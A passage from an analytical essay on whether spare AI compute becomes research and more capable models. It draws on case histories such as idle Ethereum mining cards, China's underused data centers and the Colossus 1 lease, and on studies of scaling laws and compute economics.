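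Even these year-to-year differences reflect growth the companies had planned. OpenAI knew months in advance that many of its new chips were coming, and could hire researchers and launch products to use them. Chips that become free without warning might go mostly to small experiments that are ready to start, or to customers already waiting. Finding out which would require a case where a laboratory's compute changed unexpectedly while its customers and research plans stayed the same.

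## Case histories of gluts and shortages

Sudden gluts and shortages come closest to such a test, although other things also changed during each one. A glut shows who takes up spare compute and how long it stays idle. What laboratories cut first during a shortage suggests where they would put an extra chip.

### Graphics cards after the end of Ethereum mining

Until September 2022, the cryptocurrency network Ethereum paid people to solve numerical puzzles that kept its records secure, and most of them used GPUs. On September 15, in a change called the Merge, the network stopped paying for puzzles and began to rely on people who put up its currency as a deposit. The owners of millions of GPUs lost their main way of earning money from them that day.

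Shortly before the Merge, miners were making about 900 trillion attempts at the puzzle every second. A common gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 3070, makes about 60 million, so the total matched the output of 15 million of these cards. The true number of cards is uncertain, because many miners had slower ones and some used specialized machines that can only mine.

In theory, this was a very large stock of AI compute. An RTX 3070 can perform about 4 × 10^13 16-bit operations a second, so 15 million of them have the same peak speed as roughly 600,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, more than a year after the Merge.

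Very little of this compute was useful for training large models. An RTX 3070 has 8 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on an H100. GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, so storing them would require at least 44 RTX 3070s, and training them would require several times as many.

The connections between cards were an even bigger obstacle. Cards exchange almost no data during mining, so miners often attached each one with a cheap cable that carried about 1 gigabyte a second. Training a small model with 7 billion weights requires cards to exchange about 14 gigabytes of updates at each step. Sending these updates takes about 14 seconds over a miner's cable and about 0.03 seconds over the links inside an H100 server. If each step also takes a second of calculation, the mining cards are idle more than 90 percent of the time.

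Nvidia's license for its consumer software added a legal obstacle. It prohibited use in data centers but made an exception for cryptocurrency, so the owner of a warehouse of gaming cards was allowed to mine with them but not to rent them out for AI.

Some miners switched to smaller currencies such as Ethereum Classic, but so many arrived at once that income per card collapsed, often below the cost of electricity. Others unplugged their cards or sold them second-hand, largely to gamers.

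A minority of the cards were reused for AI. The image generator Stable Diffusion had come out a month before the Merge and could run on a single good gaming card. The RTX 3090, with 24 gigabytes of memory, was popular with hobbyists and academics who wanted to run or fine-tune small models. HIVE, a mining company with about 38,000 professional-grade Nvidia GPUs, began renting some of them out for AI.

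CoreWeave had also started as an Ethereum miner, but it built its AI business by buying data center GPUs. A mining company's most transferable assets for AI were its experience of running GPUs and, in some cases, its sites and power contracts.

### China's underused AI data centers

China's glut is a fairer test because the owners bought the chips for AI. In 2022 the government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a program that encouraged companies to build data centers in western provinces, where electricity is cheap, to serve eastern cities. The success of ChatGPT then set off a rush. According to Sixth Tone's *Can China's Unused Data Centers Get a Second Life?*, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data center projects between late 2023 and early 2024.

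Signs of a glut appeared quickly. The Star's *Tech war* (2024) reported warnings that many centers were idle for lack of demand, although its figure of less than 5 percent use was for ordinary processors in private companies' servers. In a Reuters investigation carried by Malay Mail (July 2025), four sources put the use of China's data centers at around 20 to 30 percent. Reuters also found more than 100 canceled projects in the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Government purchases for such centers still rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

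The most useful measure of the glut comes from *全国500座智算中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. It cites a government-affiliated research institute which found that China's AI data centers had about 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. The other 2.4 billion chip-hours equal about 270,000 chips idle all year. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. By simple division, the unused chip-hours were enough for about 860 such runs.

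But most of those chip-hours couldn't have trained a model like V3, and some of the gloomier estimates overstate how much was free. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026) reports that Zhang Jin of Tencent's cloud division calculates a use rate of 30 percent by multiplying the share of time that chips carry a load, about half, by the share of their rated performance they reach when they do, about 60 percent. Only the time when chips carry no load could be rented to somebody else. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (观察者网, 2026) criticizes an even gloomier estimate, that 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, for lumping AI centers together with ordinary web hosting.

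#### Why the chips stayed idle

Local officials' reasons for building computing centers had little to do with customers. According to 虎嗅网, their superiors judged them by the money invested, the number of racks and the theoretical computing speed, while potential customers cared about what it cost to get an answer from a model. One rural county in Shandong planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan.

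Sixth Tone blames DeepSeek for the idle centers. DeepSeek's R1 model matched a leading OpenAI model with far less compute, which persuaded many Chinese companies to adapt DeepSeek's models instead of training their own. Of 144 companies that registered language models in 2024, only about 10 percent were still investing in large-scale training when Sixth Tone's article appeared. This shift probably did hurt centers built for training, but total demand for AI grew. China's daily use of AI models rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to 科技四少. The centers stayed idle despite this roughly 1,400-fold increase, so they must have been unable to serve much of the new demand.

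郭 (2026), in *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”*, shows where the mismatch lay:

- **Location.** Western provinces had 32.6 percent of China's AI compute but an estimated 11 percent of the demand, while the east had 55.9 percent of the compute and 74 percent of the demand. A signal from some remote areas takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for uses such as self-driving cars.
- **Brand of chip.** Centers with Nvidia or Huawei chips were nearly full, and some five-year-old high-end cards were worth 70 percent of their original price. Most centers with lesser-known Chinese chips were idle, because customers would have had to rewrite their software for chips with poor tools and support.
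- **Operator.** Telecom companies and big cloud providers did well. The idle capacity belonged mostly to small data center companies and local state-owned platforms, many of which built a hall and waited for tenants.

Remoteness can't be the whole explanation, because training and batches of non-urgent requests don't need quick replies. The brand of chip and the operator's skill matter for every kind of work. *“算力荒”“算力躺”并存怎么破* (*Economic Daily*, 2026) describes a center where utilization stayed low because the staff didn't know the chips' basic software well, until engineers from the manufacturer moved in and raised it above 80 percent.

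#### Attempts to pool the spare capacity

Beijing responded by trying to slow construction and sell the surplus. Malay Mail reports that a 2025 national review banned local governments from joining small computing projects and was to require other projects to have a purchase agreement and a minimum rate of use. The industry ministry also worked with the three state telecom companies on a network that would sell computing power from many centers through one cloud service, with standard connections nationwide by 2028. Customers would specify how much power they needed without having to know which chips supplied it.

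That is hard when the chips differ so much. A program written for Nvidia's software doesn't run unchanged on a Huawei chip, and a job spread across several makes of chip runs far less efficiently. Some cities tried subsidies, and a new center in Zhengzhou reportedly gave local companies vouchers for free computing.

By mid-2026 the national network had connected about 70 percent of the country's AI compute, according to 科技四少, and 郭 counts 578 pools of computing resources across 31 provinces. Connecting a chip to the network lets customers find it but doesn't make it suitable for their work. In November 2026 *Economic Daily* was still calling for reliable ways to meter usage and settle payments between different owners. Without them, one center has little reason to run another's jobs.

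It is unclear whether use has improved. Chinese newspapers were still quoting the 36.8 percent figure in the fall of 2026, but it comes from 2025 data. In one western computing park, new halls meant for 100,000 Chinese-made chips were less than 20 percent filled. But Alibaba's chief executive said that hardly any cards in the company's cloud were idle, and one leading AI company had stopped accepting new subscribers because it was nearly out of compute. China has therefore had both a glut and a shortage for at least two years.

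### How long a glut can last

Optical fiber is the standard example of a glut that lasted for years and then proved useful. Telecom companies laid huge amounts of fiber in the United States during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Sixth Tone cites estimates that as much as 85 to 95 percent of it went unused after the crash. Much of it was still unused several years later, partly because engineers had learned to send more data through the strands already in use. Cheap capacity then helped companies such as Google and Netflix grow.

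Fiber can sit unused until demand arrives because it lasts for decades and new equipment at each end makes it faster, but a chip's speed is fixed when it is built. Epoch AI estimates that new chips offer 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. At that rate, after a chip has been left idle for five years, new ones are 3.7 times as cost-effective. The old chip may still be worth running then, especially in a shortage, but it has lost most of its advantage. The buildings and power connections of China's empty data centers are more like fiber, and a new owner could fill them with better chips.

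### Colossus 1

The third glut ended within weeks. xAI built Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 to train its Grok models, and finished the first stage in 122 days. By the spring of 2026, SpaceX had taken over xAI and was moving model training to the newer Colossus 2.

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company would take all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 GPUs and 300 megawatts of power, within the month. Epoch AI estimates that the site has about 300,000 H100e. This is a large addition for Anthropic, which Epoch AI estimates had at least 1 million H100e at the end of 2025.

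#### Why SpaceX gave it up

SpaceX's share prospectus called the lease a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg, attributes the unused capacity to technical problems. SpaceX had wanted to train its most advanced models on three sites at once, but delays in the connection between Colossus 1 and the other two, more than ten miles away, and Colossus 1's aging network equipment prevented this.

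Colossus 1 also mixes several kinds of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* cites the investment bank Mirae Asset's breakdown of about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. The article attributes xAI's low MFU of 11 percent to fast chips waiting for slow ones during training runs.

That can't be the main cause. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so only the 20,000 GB200s would have to wait for slower chips. If each GB200 is worth about 2.5 H100s, the site has the peak speed of 250,000 H100s. Running every chip at the pace of an H100 would reduce that to 220,000, a loss of 12 percent, and xAI could avoid this loss by giving the GB200s a separate job. Mixing chips would waste far more speed in the planned three-site cluster, because Colossus 2 consists of Blackwell chips, which would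 lose about 60 percent of their speed if they had to keep pace with H100s.

xAI had used Colossus 1 to train Grok 4, but it apparently couldn't form part of the larger cluster that SpaceX wanted for the next generation. SpaceX could still have used it for experiments or to serve Grok's users, but Grok needed less compute than expected. Its monthly downloads fell from 20 million in January 2026 to 8.3 million in April. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and its AI division had just lost $2.5 billion in a quarter.

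Neither problem matters much for serving customers, because one server or a small group can answer a request alone, and the operator can send heavier requests to the faster chips.

#### The terms of the lease

The two companies have enlarged the deal since May. In *Anthropic and SpaceX*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus with those in Anthropic's filing from four months later.

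| Term | SpaceX's filing, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the lease runs its full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | 2029 |
| Earliest notice to cancel | After three months | January and March 2027 |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The June terms already included part of Colossus 2 and covered about 325,000 GPUs. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic was paying roughly $5.30 per GPU-hour, more than twice the typical one-year contract price of an H100 that March. Some of the GPUs were newer and worth more than an H100, but the price still suggests that Anthropic badly wanted compute it could use immediately.

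Elon Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short notice period. According to The Next Web, he also said that the company might need the compute back if supplies became very tight. Willison (2026) recorded in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk also reserved the right to reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. SpaceX told regulators that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". A tenant that could lose its chips in three months has good reason to use them for inference, which is easier to move elsewhere than a long research program.

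#### How customer traffic can free chips for research

Anthropic did use the site to serve customers. It said the capacity would directly benefit Claude's paying subscribers, and it doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool the same day. Techopedia quotes Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, as saying the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus". Judging only by how the leased chips were used, one would conclude that the third link had failed.

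But a laboratory that can move work between chips should be judged by what happens to its whole fleet. Suppose a laboratory uses 500 chips for research and 500 to serve customers, and demand grows until serving every customer would take 700. The laboratory then leases 250 more chips that are suitable only for inference.

Suppose a laboratory owns 1,000 chips, split evenly between research and serving customers, and leases 250 more when customer demand rises to 700 chips. The 250 leased chips and 450 of its own serve customers, which leaves 550 for research. If the laboratory would otherwise have met the demand by taking 200 chips from research, leaving 300, the lease adds 250 chips to research, even though the leased chips all serve customers. If it would instead have turned customers away and kept 500 chips for research, the lease adds only 50.

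Anthropic was probably closer to the second situation at first. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) described "aggressive rate caps" before the deal, so the company had been turning work away. It raised the limits as soon as it had more chips. The lease could have helped research more later, because rising demand would have forced harder choices without it. Anthropic was well placed to make the switch because its software can move work between different makers' chips. Neither company has published the figures needed to work out how many chips research gained.

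#### What happened to Grok

The lease also hurt research at SpaceX, though the damage seemed small at first because the company was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, which Musk said he would keep for SpaceX's own AI. But eWeek's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal* reported that Reflection AI, a startup that develops open-weight models, would rent part of Colossus 2 for $150 million a month from July. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs from October.

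By November, leasing was competing directly with Grok for compute. According to IT之家's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The New York Times*, Musk told employees that SpaceX would earn more by renting compute to its rivals than by devoting all of it to its own products. He made some engineers justify their GPU use every week and briefly renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) adds that Musk sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

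SpaceX was using the chips in the first lease badly, but its own researchers seem to have wanted the chips in later ones. The later leases may still speed up AI progress if the tenant's researchers are better or have more promising experiments waiting, but they would do so without reducing idle compute.

### Rationing at the laboratories

Leading laboratories have openly rationed compute in two periods. The first was in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted far more users than OpenAI had planned for. In May, Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that it would prefer people to use its products less. Subscribers could send GPT-4 only 25 messages every three hours for much of that spring, and in November OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers for about a month.

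OpenAI therefore limited its customers in a year when it kept training new models. It chose not to halt research, which would have let it serve more customers.

In the second period, which began in 2025, research sometimes lost compute to products. OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT in March 2025, and so many people used it that Altman said the company's GPUs were "melting". OpenAI temporarily limited its use, but this wasn't enough. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later said the company had moved a lot of compute from research to the product, and described this as sacrificing the future for the present.

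This is the reverse of DeepSeek's practice of lending serving machines to researchers at night. A laboratory can delay an experiment more easily than it can keep a paying customer waiting, so research chips act as a reserve for busy periods. Spare chips that arrive during a successful launch will probably go to customers or replace chips that researchers have just lost, while those that arrive in a quiet month may go to experiments.

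A shortage can also keep finished models from being released. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had better models than it was offering but lacked the capacity to release them. Extra compute would then have given users more capable AI without improving OpenAI's best model.

Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by the time of the Colossus deal, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. No supplier could have more than tripled Anthropic's compute in that time. Paying users ran into message caps, slower service at peak hours and strict limits on coding sessions. Anthropic also began charging more of its customers by usage, which rations compute by price.

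### US chip controls on China

US export controls are a different kind of test because they restricted compute for reasons unrelated to demand. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower chip-to-chip links to comply with the rules, but the government banned it too a year later. The rules have changed several times since, and Chinese companies have also obtained chips through smuggling and by renting them abroad, so the controls made compute scarcer and more expensive without cutting it off.

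DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money. He estimated that Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to less efficient models and training methods and half to less efficient use of data. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips and having to go back to Nvidia's.

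In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous compute to the next generation of research, while just serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American laboratories within three to five years at no more than 20 percent. If Lin was right, the shortage hurt Alibaba's research more than its customers. That suggests an extra chip might have been especially valuable to the company's research, provided it wasn't used to serve customers instead.

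The shortage has continued. 虎嗅网 estimates that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can produce about 2.6 million AI chips a year on its most suitable production lines, while demand for Chinese-made AI chips exceeds 4.2 million. Advanced imported GPUs cost several times as much in China as elsewhere, according to 郭. Chinese companies have built or rented much of their capacity in Southeast Asia instead. Chinese backers account for about a third of the $49 billion invested in computing in the Malaysian state of Johor.

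Chinese models nevertheless stayed close. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and in May it described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality". By 郭's figures, the United States had 68.9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, 4.8 times as much as China's 14.5 percent. The compute used in leading training runs has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so by this measure a seven-month lag is equivalent to about a 2.4-fold gap in compute, which is smaller than the gap between the two countries' stocks of chips.

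Part of the explanation is that scarcity pushed engineers to save compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on only 2,048 H800s and reserved part of each chip to manage communication, which helped make up for the slow links between chips. V3 also activates only a small part of its weights for each token, which reduces the number of calculations. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to work on the links, though it would also have gained from activating fewer weights.

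Followers can also copy what leaders have already tested, so a small gap in quality doesn't show that compute matters little. Chinese models might have fallen further behind if American laboratories with more compute hadn't gone first. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that its V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models, and blamed a lack of training compute.

The controls also partly explain China's glut. Developers were desperate for compute, yet they left hundreds of thousands of chips idle at home, and some went to Malaysia to rent others. Chips that couldn't run a laboratory's software, or that sat in badly run clusters, did little to relieve the scarcity.

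### The cases side by side

The table sets each case against the four links. In the two shortages, the entries describe what happened to the compute that was available.

| Case | Put to work | On AI | On research | More capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum mining cards, from 2022 | Partly, mostly for games and other currencies | A minority | Small projects by hobbyists and academics | Little effect on leading models |
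| China's AI data centers, 2023–2026 | 36.8% of chip-hours in 2025 | Mostly | A minority, as demand moved toward inference | No clear effect |
| Colossus 1, 2026 | Yes, within weeks | Yes | Indirectly, by freeing other Anthropic chips | Plausible but unmeasured |
| Rationing by laboratories, 2023 and 2025–2026 | Yes | Yes | Protected in 2023, cut for a product launch in 2025 | Some finished models held back |
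| US chip controls on China, from 2022 | Good chips yes, many others no | Yes | Squeezed by customers at Alibaba | About seven months behind |

Five cases are too few to give a reliable rate of conversion, and they are not a random sample. Journalists write about a glut when it is large, embarrassing or ends in a spectacular deal. If a company leaves a tenth of its chips unused for a year and nobody measures it, there is no record of the idle capacity, which makes absorption look more reliable than it is. The opposite error is also possible, since a laboratory that runs experiments on idle chips over a weekend has no reason to announce it. The missing cases of both kinds are probably smaller and more ordinary than the ones in the table, and there may be far more of them.

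## Experiments and comparisons on whether more compute makes better models

Case histories can show who used spare chips, but they are a poor test of whether the resulting research led to more capable models, because nobody can see the model that a laboratory would have built with fewer chips. Researchers can get closer to an answer by training many models that differ mainly in compute, or by comparing hundreds of released models statistically.

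### Returns to a larger training run

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of a text. As training compute C increases, the loss usually falls along a curve of the form

loss = E + k / C^a

where E is a floor that more compute can't lower, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from small runs. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI fitted a simpler version without the floor and found an exponent of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute reduces the loss by 11 percent. Such scaling laws help a laboratory predict how a large run will turn out, but it isn't obvious what an 11 percent lower loss does for somebody using the model.

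Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related compute directly to test results. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. For models from the same developer and period, they found

ln(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C

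where p is the share of correct answers. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, so a score of 50 percent becomes 69 percent. Adding 20 percent to a training run raises a score of 50 percent to just under 52.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the best models to compute. Across all 809 models, however, compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores. Even after the researchers controlled for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

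The estimate for the best models may be too high, because it depends on a nearly 5,000-fold rise in training compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, eight times as much as Grok 4, the largest known run. The middle of Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time suggests about 3 × 10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 40 percent. In that case, the rise was less than 400-fold, and other improvements account for more of the gain.

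The equation also includes only the compute used in the final training run. If a laboratory uses spare chips for experiments that lead to better training data, the equation attributes the gain to the developer or the model, and the estimated effect of compute stays the same.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Much of the recent growth in training compute has gone to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring the returns. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion weights on math problems with checkable answers. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The share of successful attempts followed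 an S-shaped curve:

gain so far = (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 30 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with a C_mid of 5,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1. It reaches 45 percent after 5,000 GPU-hours, 54 percent after 20,000 and 58.6 percent after 100,000. The last fivefold increase in compute adds less than 5 points.

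Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. But the curve's ceiling depended on the training method. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 percent. A change that reduced the time chips spent waiting left the ceiling about the same but let the model approach it with less compute. Some methods that did well in short runs fell behind in long ones.

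A laboratory whose model is close to its ceiling therefore gains little from training it longer on spare chips. It may gain more by using them to look for a better method.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found similar regularities outside language models. For agents trained in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax, small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. The predictions were much more accurate for Elo scores, which rate players relative to each other, than for average game scores. Math problems and games both provide a clear score, though, and returns to compute could be quite different for work that is hard to grade.

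Extra compute can also improve answers after training by letting a model reason for longer or try a problem several times. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten. The extra attempts help only if somebody can recognize the right answer. They also leave the model's weights unchanged, so the improvement lasts only while the extra chips are available.

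### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains why GPT-5 probably had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If final runs had kept their share of the budget, GPT-5's would have been much larger than GPT-4.5's.

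Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, the later phases that include reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, new reasoning techniques made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could spend $2 million on post-training and cut the pre-training bill from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance. The size of the saving is a rough guess and depends on the test.

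OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, each slower and more expensive, as well as training tasks and data that didn't exist yet. OpenAI had little time because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve.

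The extra chips could still have contributed to GPT-5 through the experiments that made its training method work. The size of final training runs is therefore a poor guide to where new compute goes, and it can shrink while research spending and capability both increase. Epoch AI expected the drop in run size to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could scale up reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would soon use as much compute as pre-training.

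Even the amount of compute in a final training run can be hard to define. A large model may generate the data used to train a smaller one, and it is debatable whether the large model's compute should count toward the smaller model's total.

### How much compute better algorithms need

If experiments are the main use of R&D compute, the value of spare chips depends on how many chips it takes to find a better algorithm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, Barnett estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments took and how fast the hardware was. The table converts some of the results into H100s.

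| Innovation | What it does | Time on one H100 at peak speed | Hardware used, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, 2016 | Splits text into tokens | 2.5 hours | 0.02 |
| Transformer, 2017 | Provides the design of most language models | 11 hours | 0.09 |
| ZeRO, 2020 | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 7 days | 2.5 |

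About half of the 36 innovations needed no more hardware than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no operations because they only rearranged a calculation without changing its result, although testing them could still require many chips at once. But among the innovations with significant compute needs, the number of operations rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the typical innovation would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s by 2028.

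These figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, which may need far more compute than the original paper did. Barnett also had to leave out the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On the other hand, researchers with fewer chips might have found the same ideas with smaller experiments.

An idea that takes little compute to discover may still need a lot of compute to be most useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) treated the switch to the transformer as equivalent to having about seven times as much compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the advantage grows with scale. An older design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By this account, a university could have discovered the transformer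 with a few chips, but a company with thousands of chips would have gained the most from it.

### Whether chips can make up for a lack of researchers

Spare chips speed up research less if a laboratory has too few people to use them. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is well above one, a laboratory can compensate for a small staff by running more experiments. When σ is close to zero, extra chips do little without more researchers, just as extra trucks do little without more drivers.

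*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As chips became cheaper relative to salaries, the laboratories used much more compute per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. In a second model, research depends on the number of experiments run near the size of the latest models, and each experiment gets more expensive as models grow. This model gives a σ of −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

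Suppose compute and researchers have equal weight in the formula, and a laboratory doubles its R&D compute but keeps the same staff. Its research effort rises by 47 percent if σ is 2.58, but only 8 percent if σ is 0.1.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, for lack of data, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of their second equation, which leaves little for the price of chips to explain and pushes the estimate toward zero. The assumption also conflicts with OpenAI's spending in 2024, when final runs took only about a tenth of R&D compute. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed a σ of one, which lies between the two estimates.

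Another way to estimate the effect of compute is to look at how laboratories spend their research budgets. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a laboratory that spends well will match each input's share of the budget to how much that input contributes. If compute takes two thirds of the budget, one percent more compute adds about 0.67 percent to research effort. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave at most two thirds for compute. An estimate for OpenAI in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) implies that one percent more compute adds only 0.33 percent.

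Gan assumes a research elasticity of 0.5, midway between these figures. If a laboratory's R&D compute rises from 50 units to 70, research speeds up by 12 percent with an elasticity of 0.33 and by 25 percent with 0.67. Better evidence would come from giving research teams random amounts of extra compute. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the chips, twice the staff or both.

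### A forecast of slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues also forecast how AI would progress if compute grew more slowly. They measure progress by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate.

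The forecast rests on three main assumptions:

- The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
- Algorithms improve only through compute spent on experiments.
- Experiments and training keep the same shares of R&D compute.

Under these assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's spending projections from 2025 implied slower compute growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI that succeeds half the time at one-month tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that succeeds at them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than it would on the old trend.

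As a partial test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had used much the same methods at every size. The time horizon rose in proportion to training compute raised to the power of 0.454, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. The gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. If returns diminish in this way, slower compute growth would delay models' ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

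The historical trend can't show that compute caused the progress, because staff, data and investment also grew. When the forecast includes human researchers, halving compute growth reduces progress by about 45 percent instead of 50. But the forecast doesn't account for AI systems that speed up research themselves. It may also have started from too slow a trend, since METR now finds that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Some of the progress also came from generating more tokens per task, about 100,000 times as many for leading systems after seven years.

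Under the same model, a laboratory that uses spare compute to permanently increase its R&D compute by 20 percent eventually lengthens its AI systems' time horizon by roughly 11 to 18 percent, depending on whether the calculation includes human researchers. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, this puts the laboratory about five to seven weeks ahead of where it would have been.

### Comparing laboratories

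xAI is the clearest example of a company with many chips and no clear lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably inefficient for their size. Meta had a similar problem with Llama 4 Behemoth, which used more than three times the training compute of GPT-4 without clearly beating its rivals' best models. Over the same period, most leading models used less than that.

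Some laboratories have built competitive models with less compute than OpenAI. Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, even though its models had been ahead at coding for much of that year. DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI speculatively estimates that OpenAI used ten times as much to train o1, a comparable model.

These examples are weaker evidence against the importance of compute than they seem. xAI had an MFU of 11 percent, so it got much less useful work from its chips than their number suggests. It was also founded only in 2023 and might have been much further behind with fewer chips. DeepSeek released R1 after o1 had shown that reasoning models worked.

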